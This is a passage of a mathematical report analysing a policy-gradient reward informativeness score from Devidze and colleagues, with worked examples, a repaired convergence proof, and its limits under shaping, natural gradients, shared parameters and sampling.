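The value $\hat V_h^\pi(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q_h^\pi$ over the learner's actions, and it comes from the term $-\pi(b \mid s)$ in the derivative. Subtracting it from $\hat Q_h^\pi$ gives $\hat A_h^\pi$, the learner's $h$-step advantage under the candidate reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that the exact policy gradient has the same form, with the full-horizon advantage and a constant factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

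The gradient of $M$ follows in the same way. Neither $d^*$ nor $A^*$ depends on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta(s,b)} = d^*(s)\, \pi(b \mid s)\, \Big(A^*(s,b) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big), \qquad A^*(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^*(s,a).$$

To first order, the change in $M$ is the sum over all parameters of the change in the parameter times this derivative:

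$$M(\theta') \approx M(\theta) + \alpha \sum_s d^*(s)\, d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2 \Big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big)\, \hat A_h^\pi(s,a).$$

Both $\alpha$ and $M(\theta)$ are the same for every candidate, so the paper drops them. What remains is the score:

$$I_h(\hat R) = \sum_s d^*(s)\, d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2 \Big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big)\, \hat A_h^\pi(s,a).$$

### What each factor does

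The learner changes its behaviour only in states it visits, and it takes larger steps in those it visits often. Agarwal and colleagues describe a small $d^\pi(s)$ as acting like a lower learning rate in $s$. The other distribution, $d^*(s)$, comes from the performance measure. The formula multiplies the two, so a state contributes only if both the learner and the target visit it.

The squared probability also has two sources. The update moves an action's parameter in proportion to how often the learner takes that action, and a given change in the parameter shifts the action's probability in proportion to that probability. So an action the learner takes 1% of the time has a weight of only 0.0001.

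The centred advantage $A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)$ compares an action with the learner's current average. It is positive for any action that beats this average, even a suboptimal one. The last factor, $\hat A_h^\pi(s,a)$, measures how strongly the candidate reward pushes the learner towards the action. The score rises when the candidate reward pushes the learner towards actions that are better than its current average and away from those that are worse.

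With two actions the formula becomes simpler. Suppose the learner takes the better action with probability $p$, the mistake has a true cost of $\bar\delta$, and the two actions differ by $\rho$ in $h$-step value under the candidate. The state then contributes

$$2\, d^*(s)\, d^\pi(s)\, p^2 (1-p)^2\, \bar\delta\, \rho.$$

This is largest when the learner is undecided ($p = 0.5$). It falls towards zero when the learner almost always chooses correctly, because there is little left to gain, and when it almost always chooses wrongly, because it rarely tries the better action.

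In the earlier example with three states in a row, one candidate gave a bonus of 0.9 for stepping right in state 2, and the other gave a penalty of 0.81 for staying in state 1. Suppose the learner starts in state 1, stays there 90% of the time, and steps right 99% of the time in states 2 and 3. At $h=1$, the penalty then contributes about 800 times as much to the new score as the bonus, but the 2021 score ranked the bonus higher for every learner.

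A low score can mean that the reward is uninformative or that the learner is stuck. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero, however bad the policy is. Scores are comparable when they come from the same learner at the same moment, but we learn little about the rewards by comparing a score from early in training with a later one.

### Looking one reward ahead

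Devidze and colleagues use the score with $h=1$ in practice. The learner's advantage then reduces to the immediate reward minus its average over the learner's actions:

$$I_1(\hat R) = \sum_s d^*(s)\, d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2 \Big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big)\Big(\hat R(s,a) - \hat R(s,\pi)\Big),$$

with $\hat R(s,\pi) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\hat R(s,b)$. No planning under the candidate reward is necessary any more.

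The paper's general formula sums the $h+1$ rewards from time 0 to time $h$, so it includes two rewards at $h=1$, but the paper's special case for $h=1$ includes only one. This report uses $h$ for the number of rewards, which matches the special case.

The difference can be large. For the coin-flipping learner in the corridor, trained on the true reward, only cell C contributes to the score with one reward. With two, B contributes as much as C, so the score doubles. The paper's appendix also omits the reward from the written-out sum for $h=1$, while Devidze's dissertation prints the sum in full.

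Devidze and colleagues favor a small $h$ because, they say, the reward designed this way provides stronger signals. For a group of different learners, they suggest summing the scores for several values of $h$, much as in the 2021 score.

### Three actions and two rewards

The following calculation is not from the paper. A task has a single state and ends after one action. Its three actions have target advantages 0, −1 and −4, and the learner chooses each with probability 1/3. One candidate reward function, (1, 0, 0), gives a reward of 1 for the best action only. The other, (1, 1, 0), gives 1 for either of the best two actions.

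| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target advantage | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Target advantage, centred | 5/3 | 2/3 | −7/3 |
| Reward (1, 0, 0), centred | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Reward (1, 1, 0), centred | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

Both state distributions equal 1 because there is only one state, and the squared probability is 1/9 for every action. The scores are

$$I_1(1,0,0) = \tfrac19\left(\tfrac{10}{9} - \tfrac29 + \tfrac79\right) = \tfrac{5}{27}, \qquad I_1(1,1,0) = \tfrac19\left(\tfrac59 + \tfrac29 + \tfrac{14}{9}\right) = \tfrac{7}{27}.$$

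We can check the scores by following the update. Each parameter changes by $\alpha$ times the probability times the centred reward, so the first reward changes the three parameters by $\alpha(2/9, -1/9, -1/9)$. To first order, the probabilities then change by $\alpha(2/27, -1/27, -1/27)$. Multiplying these changes by the target advantages and summing gives a gain of $\alpha(0 + 1/27 + 4/27) = 5\alpha/27$. Under the second reward, the probabilities change by $\alpha(1/27, 1/27, -2/27)$, and the gain is $\alpha(0 - 1/27 + 8/27) = 7\alpha/27$. Divided by $\alpha$, both gains match the scores.

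The reward that does not distinguish between the two better actions produces the larger gain because it moves probability away from the worst action twice as fast, and that action lowers the expected return the most. The approximation is also reasonably accurate for a larger step. With $\alpha = 1$, the exact gains are 0.194 and 0.243, compared with predictions of 0.185 and 0.259.

### Candidates need a common scale

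The learner's advantage is a weighted sum of the candidate's rewards, so the score is linear in the reward, and doubling every reward doubles the score. In the three-action example, (2, 0, 0) scores 10/27 and overtakes (1, 1, 0), although it gives the learner no more information than (1, 0, 0). The larger score is correct as a prediction, because a policy-gradient learner takes a step twice as long. But a designer could get the same effect by doubling the step size.

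Limiting the size of the rewards does not fully solve this. Devidze and colleagues bound the absolute value of the rewards in their theoretical analysis, but (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1) both have a maximum absolute value of 1, and they score 7/27 and 14/27. The second set of rewards is the first doubled and shifted down by 1. Centring removes anything that is the same for all actions in a state, so the shift has no effect and the doubling accounts for the whole difference in score.

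A stricter method would divide each score by the length of the parameter update the reward causes, so that only the update's direction matters. The updates from (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) happen to be equally long, so the original comparison is fair in this sense. The cosine of the angle between the update and the direction of steepest improvement in $M$ is 0.69 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.97 for (1, 1, 0).

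Linearity also reduces the computation needed to score many candidates. At $h=1$ the score is $\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\hat R(s,a)$, where the weights depend on the learner and the target but not on the candidate. In the example they are 5/27, 2/27 and −7/27. A designer with 16 candidates from a language model would compute the weights once, then only multiply and add for each candidate. Among rewards with values between −1 and 1, the highest-scoring one is 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. In the example this is (1, 1, −1), which still gives the two better actions the same reward.

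### Shaping changes the score only at short horizons

The changes in the potential $\Phi$ that shaping adds to the reward cancel over $h$ steps, except for the first term and the last, so the $h$-step value of an action changes by $-\Phi(s)$ plus $\gamma^h$ times the expected potential of the state $s_h$ reached after $h$ steps. The first part is the same for every action, and the centring removes it. The learner's advantage under the shaped reward is therefore

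$$\hat A'_h(s,a) = \hat A_h(s,a) + \gamma^h\Big(\mathbb E\left[\Phi(s_h) \mid s,a\right] - \mathbb E\left[\Phi(s_h) \mid s\right]\Big),$$

where the learner chooses all actions after $a$ and, in the last term, the first action as well.

At $h=1$ the extra term compares the potentials of the next states, so the score can differ between a reward and its shaped version. As $h$ grows, $\gamma^h$ shrinks the term, which vanishes at an infinite horizon if the potential is bounded. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) notes that this holds for any policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping shifts action values by the same state-dependent amount for agents that also get a bonus for keeping their behaviour random.

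The table shows the scores for the corridor with a coin-flipping learner. The scores are in units of 0.0001 because the values in both state distributions are small. The second reward uses the optimal values as its potential, and the third is the second scaled so that its largest penalty is 1.

| Reward | Score at $h=1$ | Score at infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.65 | 2.18 |
| Shaped with optimal values | 1.22 | 2.18 |
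| Shaped and rescaled | 6.41 | 11.46 |

At an infinite horizon the true reward and its shaped version have exactly the same score. At $h=1$ the sparse true reward scores higher, even though the shaped reward favours stepping right in every cell and the immediate true reward does so only in C. The cause is again scale. The true reward is 1 for the last step, whereas the largest penalty in the shaped reward is 0.19. After rescaling, the shaped reward scores almost four times as high as the true one.

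Shaping with the optimal values makes the immediate reward equal to the optimal advantage. If the target is optimal, the last two factors of the $h=1$ score are then identical, so the score is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The score may be negative under other rewards.

A designer could instead use the learner's own values under the true reward as the potential. The shaped immediate reward then equals the learner's full-horizon advantage, so its score at $h=1$ equals the true reward's score at an infinite horizon, which is 2.18 in the corridor. *SUAF* (2026), a method for approximating advantages, also uses shaping to move credit from the part of the advantage that must be approximated to the immediate reward, which is known exactly. Using the learner's own values as the potential would remove the approximation error completely, but computing them requires evaluating the policy,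 and they change whenever the policy does.

Some learners already do a version of this. In generalized advantage estimation, the learner shapes its rewards with its own value estimates, then sums them with an extra discount factor $\lambda$. It uses only the immediate shaped reward when $\lambda = 0$ and all of the shaped rewards when $\lambda = 1$. Neither $h=1$ on the original reward nor an infinite horizon describes such a learner exactly.

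### Mistakes off the target's path

$M$ is not the same as the expected true return $J$, and the difference affects which mistakes count. The performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), states how much return a learner loses compared with the target:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^*(s,a).$$

We can prove this by shaping the true reward, with the target's value function as the potential. The shaping terms telescope, so they lower the learner's return by the target's value in the starting state, which on average is $J(\pi^*)$. The left-hand side is therefore the learner's expected return under the shaped reward. The right-hand side is the same quantity, because it sums $A^*(s,a)$, the expected shaped reward for an action, over the actions the learner takes.

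The lemma and $M$ contain the same advantages, but the lemma averages over the states the learner visits, while $M$ averages over those the target visits. For the coin-flipping learner in the corridor, the lemma gives a loss of 0.38, which is the true difference between 0.81 and 0.43. Multiplied by the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, $M$ gives only 0.19, because the target passes through each cell once while the learner moves back and forth.

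Mistakes in states the target never visits do not affect the score. Suppose episodes in the corridor start in B, so the target never enters A. The coin-flipping learner spends 36% of its discounted time in A before it reaches the goal, and its mistakes there cause about a fifth of its lost return. At $h=1$, a candidate that gives a reward of 1 for each move left in A gets the same score as one without this reward, even though the reward could keep the learner in A forever.

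One remedy is to vary the starting states, because $d^*(s)$ is at least $1-\gamma$ times the probability of starting in $s$. Agarwal and colleagues need a similar assumption, that training can start in every state, to prove that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches an optimal policy.

Putting $d^\pi$ into $M$ would give the right weights but a more complicated derivative, since the states that the learner visits also change with its policy. Working this out leads back to the ordinary policy gradient. The first-order gain in true return is, up to a constant,

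$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)^2 \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2\, A^\pi(s,a)\, \hat A_h^\pi(s,a),$$

where $A^\pi$ is the learner's own advantage under the true reward. This is the more accurate prediction of the next update's effect on the true return, but in sparse tasks it gives almost no credit for progress early on. In a corridor of thirty cells, a coin-flipping learner's own advantage for stepping right in the first cell is more than 10,000 times smaller than the centred target advantage.

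Using the target's advantages avoids this problem because they are based on the return an expert could get after taking an action. A beginner may get much less. For example, a shortcut across a narrow bridge may be the best route for the target but the worst for a learner that will fall off. A reward that encourages the learner to take the shortcut can therefore have a high score and still lower the true return.

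### What "learner-independent" means

Devidze and colleagues write that their criterion does not require knowledge of the learning algorithm and relies only on the learner's policy, the true reward and the target policy. This is correct in the limited sense that nobody has to run the algorithm and the step size drops out. However, the formula contains the learner's current action probabilities and state distribution, so those values must be updated as the learner improves. It also assumes a planning horizon and a particular kind of update.

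Natural policy gradient, a widely used alternative, makes this last assumption visible. It rescales the ordinary gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that for a tabular softmax policy the rescaling cancels both weights in the update, and each parameter simply changes in proportion to the advantage. If we repeat the derivation with this update, $d^\pi(s)$ disappears and the probability is no longer squared:

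$$I^{\text{nat}}_h(\hat R) = \sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big)\hat A_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The change can reverse a ranking. The table uses the three-action example again and adds a learner that chooses the actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Learner's probabilities | Update | Score of (1, 0, 0) | Score of (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Ordinary gradient | 0.185 | 0.259 |
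| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Natural gradient | 0.556 | 0.778 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Ordinary gradient | 0.331 | 0.311 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Natural gradient | 0.780 | 0.810 |

For the uniform learner, (1, 1, 0) is better with either update. For the other learner, (1, 0, 0) is better with the ordinary gradient and (1, 1, 0) with the natural one. This learner seldom takes action 2, so the ordinary gradient hardly changes that action's parameter, and rewarding the action helps little. To choose between these two rewards, a designer would need to know both the learner's current policy and the type of update.

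The derivation also assumes a separate parameter for each action in each state. In a neural network, states share parameters, so an update in one state changes behaviour in others, an effect the formula leaves out. A Q-learner, like the one Devidze and colleagues trained in 2021, has no softmax parameters to differentiate. Their 2024 experiments used a tabular policy-gradient learner, which fits the derivation better. However, it learns from the return of a whole episode, while the score they used with it counts a single reward.

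## When the one-step score predicts learning and when it fails

The 2024 score predicts the gain from the next update, but a designer usually wants to know how fast the learner will improve over thousands of updates and where it will end up. In a very simple task the score answers all of these questions. Suppose there is one state with two actions. The learner takes the better action with probability $p$, and the candidate reward for that action is higher by $\rho$. Under exact policy-gradient updates with small steps,

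$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\rho\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. Doubling $\rho$ makes the learner follow the same path twice as fast. Of two candidates, the one with the higher one-step score therefore reaches every level of performance first, and every candidate with a positive $\rho$ leads to the same optimal policy.

Near the end of training, the probability of a mistake shrinks only like $1/(2\rho t)$. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves more generally that exact softmax policy gradient with any constant step size converges to the optimum sublinearly, so the remaining error does not shrink by a fixed factor with each update.

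With three actions, the one-step score can fail to predict how learning later proceeds. The argument for using it anyway is based on a theorem and two experiments.

### A theorem about a greedy learner

Devidze and colleagues (2024) prove that rewards chosen by the score can lead a learner to the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. In each round, the teacher finds the reward with the highest score for the learner's current policy, and the learner updates on it.

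The theorem uses the score with $h=1$ and an optimal target policy. The teacher may set a separate reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for every action in every state, with no invariance constraint. The learner is greedy, so in each state it switches completely to the action with the highest immediate reward, dividing its choices evenly if several actions tie. This learner is very different from the one the score is based on, which takes one small policy-gradient step.

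At $h=1$ the score is a weighted sum of the candidate's rewards, so the teacher can choose each reward value separately. The weight of $\hat R(s,a)$ is $d^*(s)\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,Z(s,a)$, with

$$Z(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\Big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^2\Big(A^*(s,b) - A^*(s,\pi)\Big).$$

In the proof, the reward is $+R_{\max}$ if $Z(s,a) \ge 0$ and $-R_{\max}$ otherwise. According to the proof, the learner then drops the worst action in the first round, the second worst in the next, and so on until only the best is left.

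### The proof needs a different rule for ties

The earlier example with three actions and target advantages of 0, −1 and −4 shows a gap in the argument. The table follows the printed rule from a uniform start, with $R_{\max} = 1$.

| Round | Learner's probabilities | $Z$ for the three actions | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5/9, 2/9, −7/9 | (1, 1, −1) |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4, −1/4, 0 | (1, −1, 1) |
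| 3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1, 0, −1 | (1, 1, −1) |

After round 1 the learner no longer takes action 3, so the reward for that action has zero weight and any value gives the same score. The printed rule assigns the maximum, so the greedy learner goes back to action 3, the worst action. Round 3 produces the same reward as round 1, and the learner alternates forever between an expected true reward of −0.5 and one of −2.

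Giving the minimum reward for a tie doesn't solve the problem either. The learner reaches action 1 after two rounds, but then every $Z$ is zero, all three rewards become −1, and the learner goes back to choosing evenly among the three actions.

The theorem does hold if the teacher keeps the old reward wherever the weight is zero, an unstated condition that the written steps of the proof rely on. In round 2 the reward is then (1, −1, −1), and the learner settles on action 1. The same fix works for any number of actions. The learner always chooses evenly among the remaining actions, so the sum in $Z$ is zero, and $Z$ is negative exactly for the actions that are worse than the average of all remaining actions. Each round removes at least the worst remaining action and never the best, so after at most $|\mathcal A|-1$ rounds only the best action (or several equally good ones) is left. If the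 advantages are evenly spaced, each round removes about half of the remaining actions, so eight actions take three rounds.

In states that the target never visits, $d^*(s)$ is zero, so the score doesn't constrain the reward. The theorem's claim about the whole policy fails there, but performance doesn't suffer, because a learner that follows the target everywhere else never reaches those states.

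Even with the repair, the theorem is weak evidence that the score predicts learning speed. A teacher who knows the target's advantages could scale them to fit between the limits and use them as the reward, and the greedy learner would be optimal after one round. Rewards that maximise the score can take $|\mathcal A|-1$ rounds because they have only two values and cannot distinguish the best action from the other better ones.

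### The 2024 experiments

Devidze and colleagues tested the score in new versions of Room and LineK, the two navigation tasks from their 2021 paper. In Room, the cells are now grouped into ten regions. All cells in a region share the same reward for a given action, so the teacher sets 40 numbers. LineK is now a chain of separate positions, and a tree sorts its states into five groups, so the teacher sets 15 numbers. Episodes last at most 30 steps.

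The learner was a tabular version of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions by the returns that followed them. The comparison included four reward designs:

- the original sparse reward;
- a reward that satisfies the invariance constraint and the coarse map but does not maximise any score;
- a reward that maximises the 2021 criterion;
- the adaptive reward, which maximises the 2024 score for the learner's current policy under the same constraints.

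The learner started with a uniformly random policy in one setting and with five different policies with built-in errors in the other. In Room, these five policies took a wrong action half the time at some doorways, and in LineK they did so 70% of the time in various states. The results are averages over 40 runs in Room and 30 in LineK.

Learners converged fastest with the adaptive reward in both tasks, and its advantage over the other designs was larger for learners with bad habits, as expected from a score that depends on the learner's policy. The second design serves as a control, showing that the constraints alone do not produce the improvement.

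The teacher updated the reward every five episodes and the learner updated its policy every two. Devidze and colleagues also tried updating the reward only every 100 or every 1,000 episodes, which reduced the variance between runs without affecting overall performance. At the slowest setting, the learner made 500 updates on each reward, so the chosen reward stayed useful far beyond the single update that the one-step formula describes, at least under the invariance constraint.

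Part of the speed-up may come from the size of the rewards, since doubling a reward doubles both its score and the learner's step. The constraint sets a minimum gap between actions but no maximum, so optimising the score favours large values. Devidze and colleagues report that the adaptive rewards quickly reached high magnitudes. Scaling all four rewards to the same size, or tuning the step size for each, would show how much of the speed-up comes from better information.

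As in 2021, the experiments only test rewards chosen to maximise the score, so they do not show whether the score ranks arbitrary rewards correctly. The adaptive design also replaces its reward throughout training, so we cannot compare a single reward's score with a learning curve. A ranking test would score a fixed batch of candidate rewards for the same learner, train a copy of the learner on each, and compare the order of the scores with the order of how well the copies learned. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published such a test or used the criterion. Devidze's dissertation repeats the paper's theorem and experiments.

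### A ranking that reverses on the third update

The two rewards from the three-action example show how a correct one-step ranking can mislead. For the uniform learner, (1, 1, 0) scored 7/27 and (1, 0, 0) scored 5/27. The calculation below, which is not from the paper, continues training with exact gradients and a step size of 1. The table gives the learner's expected true reward, which is 0 for a perfect learner.

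| Updates | Trained on (1, 0, 0) | Trained on (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| 1 | −1.47 | −1.42 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.24 |
| 3 | −1.02 | −1.10 |
| 10 | −0.26 | −0.74 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.50 |

The score predicts the first update correctly, and (1, 1, 0) stays slightly ahead after the second. From the third update on, (1, 0, 0) is better. Under (1, 1, 0), the learner soon stops choosing the worst action and then has nothing more to learn because the other two actions bring the same reward, so it ends up choosing each of them half the time.

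That even split depends on the uniform start. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper on softmax policies in one-state tasks, remarks that with exact gradients almost no starting point leads to a lasting mixture of tied actions. The outcome therefore depends on the learner's starting preference and not on the reward. A learner that starts with a slight preference for action 1 will drift very slowly towards a true reward of 0, and one that prefers action 2 will drift towards −1.

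An invariance constraint rules out (1, 1, 0). The version in the 2024 paper requires that every mistake cost at least as much under the candidate as under the true reward:

$$\hat A^{\pi^*}(s,a) \le A^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state and action.}$$

In the example, action 1 must get at least 1 more reward than action 2 and at least 4 more than action 3. This rules out (1, 1, 0) at any scale and allows (1, 0, 0) only if it is multiplied by at least 4. The 2021 constraint is weaker. It requires only the smaller of these two margins, 1, over both actions, so it would accept (1, 0, 0) unchanged.

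The constraint corrects the final policy, but the score still doesn't account for the later part of training. If rewards may range from −10 to 10, the highest-scoring candidate that satisfies the constraint is (10, 9, −10). This reward separates the best action from the worst by 20, but from the second best by only 1, the minimum the constraint allows. The learner will reach the optimum, but if it keeps using this reward, the last part of training will take much longer than necessary.

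Recomputing the score during training fixes this. After two updates on (1, 1, 0), the probability of the worst action has fallen from 0.33 to 0.21. The recomputed scores are 0.151 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.146 for (1, 1, 0), so a teacher who checks them would switch to (1, 0, 0). The one-step score is therefore better suited to choosing the next reward in a sequence than to choosing one reward for a whole training run.

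### Looking further ahead

If one update is too few to judge a reward, a designer could score it by its effect after several. In the example, looking three updates ahead would pick the right candidate. No experiment seems to have compared look-ahead distances for the 2024 score, but researchers have studied how far to look ahead for other parts of the learning process.

Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, trained an agent to play Snake while a second process adjusted four settings of the learning algorithm, including the discount factor. To estimate how the settings would affect performance, this process differentiated through one or more future updates. The final return was 67 with fixed settings, 85 when the process differentiated through one update, 114 with three, 97 with five and 86 with ten. The estimated direction for adjusting the settings became noisier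 with more updates, reaching almost five times the one-step noise at three updates and more than 23 times at ten. In a simpler task, where the researchers could average the noise away, using more updates always helped. The Snake figures come from only three runs each, and the one-step result varied a lot between them.

Bonnet and colleagues also tried a weighted mix of the estimates for one, two and three updates, with the most weight on the shortest. It reached a return of 115 with less than twice the noise of the one-step estimate. A similar mix might work for rewards, but every extra update requires new data from the changed policy, which brings back some of the work that a surrogate score is meant to avoid. Vuorio, Beck and Whiteson (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, note that differentiating through an entire long training run is not feasible,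 so anyone using this method has to shorten the look-ahead and accept some bias.

The bias from a short look-ahead depends on what the designer is choosing. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) studied learning rates for ordinary neural networks. Rates chosen for their short-term effect did much worse than a fixed rate tuned by hand, even with a look-ahead of 100 or 1,000 steps, because lowering the rate reduces noise immediately, while the harm from slower progress comes later. By contrast, *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) cites several earlier studies that used a one-step look-ahead and found no significant bias.

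Choosing a reward, like choosing a learning rate, can involve a trade-off between quick gains and later ones. Moving a learner away from a terrible action helps quickly, while separating the best action from the second best helps later. The one-step score is much safer to rely on when all the candidate rewards already rank the actions correctly and differ mainly in how strongly they separate them, as in the two-action task.

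### A reward that helps one algorithm and hurts another

The score can even have the wrong sign for the next update if the learner uses a different algorithm from the one in the derivation. In another calculation that is not from the paper, the learner chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and the candidate is (1, 0, 0). Although this candidate rewards only the best action, its score is −0.001 for the ordinary gradient, compared with +0.1 for the natural gradient.

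Under the ordinary gradient, the parameter of action 1 rises by 0.0475 times the step size. The parameter of action 2 falls by 0.03 times the step size, while that of action 3, which the learner takes less often, falls by only 0.0175 times the step size. Action 2 therefore becomes less likely relative to action 3, even though action 3 is far worse. To first order, the probabilities change as follows.

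| Change in probability, per unit of step size | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.0035 | −0.0050 | +0.0015 |
| Natural gradient | +0.0475 | −0.0300 | −0.0175 |

The ordinary gradient makes the worst action more likely, and the learner loses slightly more from this than it gains from taking action 1 more often. The natural gradient reduces the probability of each bad action in proportion to its current probability.

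The loss is tiny. After three updates with a step size of 1, the learner performs better than it did at the start, and (1, 0, 0) eventually leads to the optimal policy. The negative score is useful for predicting this algorithm's next update, but for nearly any other purpose, a designer would be wrong to reject the reward because of it.

### Large steps

The first-order approximation gets worse as the step size grows. For the uniform learner's next update, the score ranks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) correctly up to a step size of $3\ln 3 \approx 3.3$. With larger steps, the exact gains reverse order. At a step size of 10, they are 1.11 and 1.50, while the formula predicts 2.59 and 1.85. Both predictions are impossible, since even a perfect learner would gain only 1.67.

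A learner can still succeed with large steps. *Small steps no more* proves that a softmax learner in a one-state task converges to the best action with any constant step size, even when it estimates gradients from single samples. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it does not cover (1, 1, 0). The paper also cites an observation that softmax policies can learn with step sizes as large as $2^{14}$.

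For a candidate reward, these results guarantee that the learner ends at the best action *under the candidate*. Whether this is also the best action for the true task depends on the invariance constraint, not on the score. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinitely long training. With a large step size, performance need not improve on average from one update to the next, so a positive score no longer guarantees progress. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) argues that large steps are harmless as long as the direction of the update is correct, but warns that they can also push the policy almost completely onto a bad action, from which the learner may take a very long time to recover.

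### Shared parameters

To account for parameters that the states of a neural network share, the formula needs the Jacobian $J(s)$, a table of how strongly each parameter affects the network's output for each action in state $s$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which studies the training of language models, uses the fact that the gradient of a softmax policy always passes through this Jacobian. Define for each state the two vectors

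$$u_a(s) = d^*(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\big(A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,\pi)\big), \qquad v_a(s) = d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat A_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The first says which changes in the outputs would improve performance and the second which changes the candidate reward asks for. With shared parameters, the first-order gain is the step size times

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{s'} u(s)^{\top} J(s)\, J(s')^{\top} v(s').$$

For a tabular policy, $J(s)J(s')^\top$ is the identity matrix if the two states are the same and zero otherwise, so the score reduces to the original one. For a neural network policy, the terms for pairs of different states remain, and they can outweigh the same-state terms.

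Suppose a learner cannot tell two states apart, and both the learner and the target spend half their time in each. In the first state, action 1 is better by 1. In the second, action 2 is better by 3. The learner picks either action with probability 1/2, and the candidate reward is 1 for action 1 in the first state and 0 otherwise. The tabular formula gives a score of +1/32, but the true first-order effect is −1/16 because the update also makes action 1 more likely in the second state.

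A designer who has access to the learner's actual network can avoid this error. The double sum is the inner product of the gradient of the performance measure $M$ and the gradient of the learner's objective under the candidate. Standard software can compute both gradients without updating the policy, but their inner product is still a surrogate score.

Theory on the long-run effects of sharing is limited to simple cases. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) considers one-state tasks in which the output for each action is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the learner converges to the optimal action with any constant learning rate if the features meet certain conditions. Some condition is necessary because the learner with indistinguishable states, for example, cannot express the target policy with any setting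 of its parameters. In the experiments, Devidze trained a neural network on LineK with rewards from the 2021 criterion, and the 2024 paper used only tabular learners.

### Sampled gradients

The score predicts the average update, but a real learner follows noisy estimates of it. Adding 10 to all three rewards turns (1, 1, 0) into (11, 11, 10). The score stays the same because the formula subtracts the average reward. The simplest version of REINFORCE, however, multiplies each sampled update by the reward itself. For the uniform learner, this makes the variance of a single-sample estimate about 200 times as large, although the average update is unchanged. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far, removes most of this extra noise. Without a baseline, two candidates with equal scores can need very different numbers of samples.

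Sampling also affects the choice of algorithm. In the example with probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, the natural gradient looked far better than the ordinary one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that such comparisons can reverse when the learner has to estimate gradients from its own actions. The paper defines an algorithm's committal rate as how fast the probability of an action approaches 1 if the learner keeps sampling it. An algorithm that commits quickly can converge faster than $1/t$, but it then has some chance of never finding the best action. Algorithms that are certain to find the best action cannot converge faster than $1/t$.

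If the natural gradient uses a constant step size and the first few samples happen to be of a mediocre action with a positive reward, that action's probability can rise so fast that the learner never tries anything else. The ordinary softmax update contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which slows this rise by shrinking as the action becomes more likely. *Small steps no more* uses this property to prove that, with this update, the learner never stops trying at least two different actions. A score based on exact gradients leaves out the risk of settling on a mediocre action, which may be the most important thing to know about the natural gradient.

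### Poor exploration

The score gives little weight to states that the learner rarely visits, and in long tasks these weights become extremely small. In a corridor of thirty cells with a discount factor of 0.9, a coin-flipping learner that starts in the first cell spends less than a millionth as much discounted time in the last cell as in the first. The true reward appears only in the last cell, so at $h=1$ it scores almost zero. This accurately predicts the next update, because the learner will almost certainly not have reached the last cell by then.

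Because the teacher knows the target's advantages, the score can identify a useful reward for the first cells before the learner has ever succeeded. As the learner gets further, the distribution of states it visits, $d^\pi(s)$, shifts towards the goal. The rewards move with it only if the teacher recomputes the score. Otherwise they stay in the states the learner visited as a beginner.

The score does not measure the value of exploration. Some designers add a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, and Devidze's dissertation describes a method that combines such a bonus with a learned reward. At $h=1$, the bonus raises the score only where it favours actions that have a higher advantage under the target policy than the learner's average. If the bonus leads the learner to unfamiliar states through a worse action, the score is negative, even if what the learner finds there would speed up the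 rest of its training. This matters little when an expert's advantages are available, because the expert can reward the right actions directly. But if the advantages come from a mediocre target policy, a low score for exploration could lead the designer to reject a reward that would have produced a better policy than the target.

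## Advantages as rewards for steps of reasoning in language models

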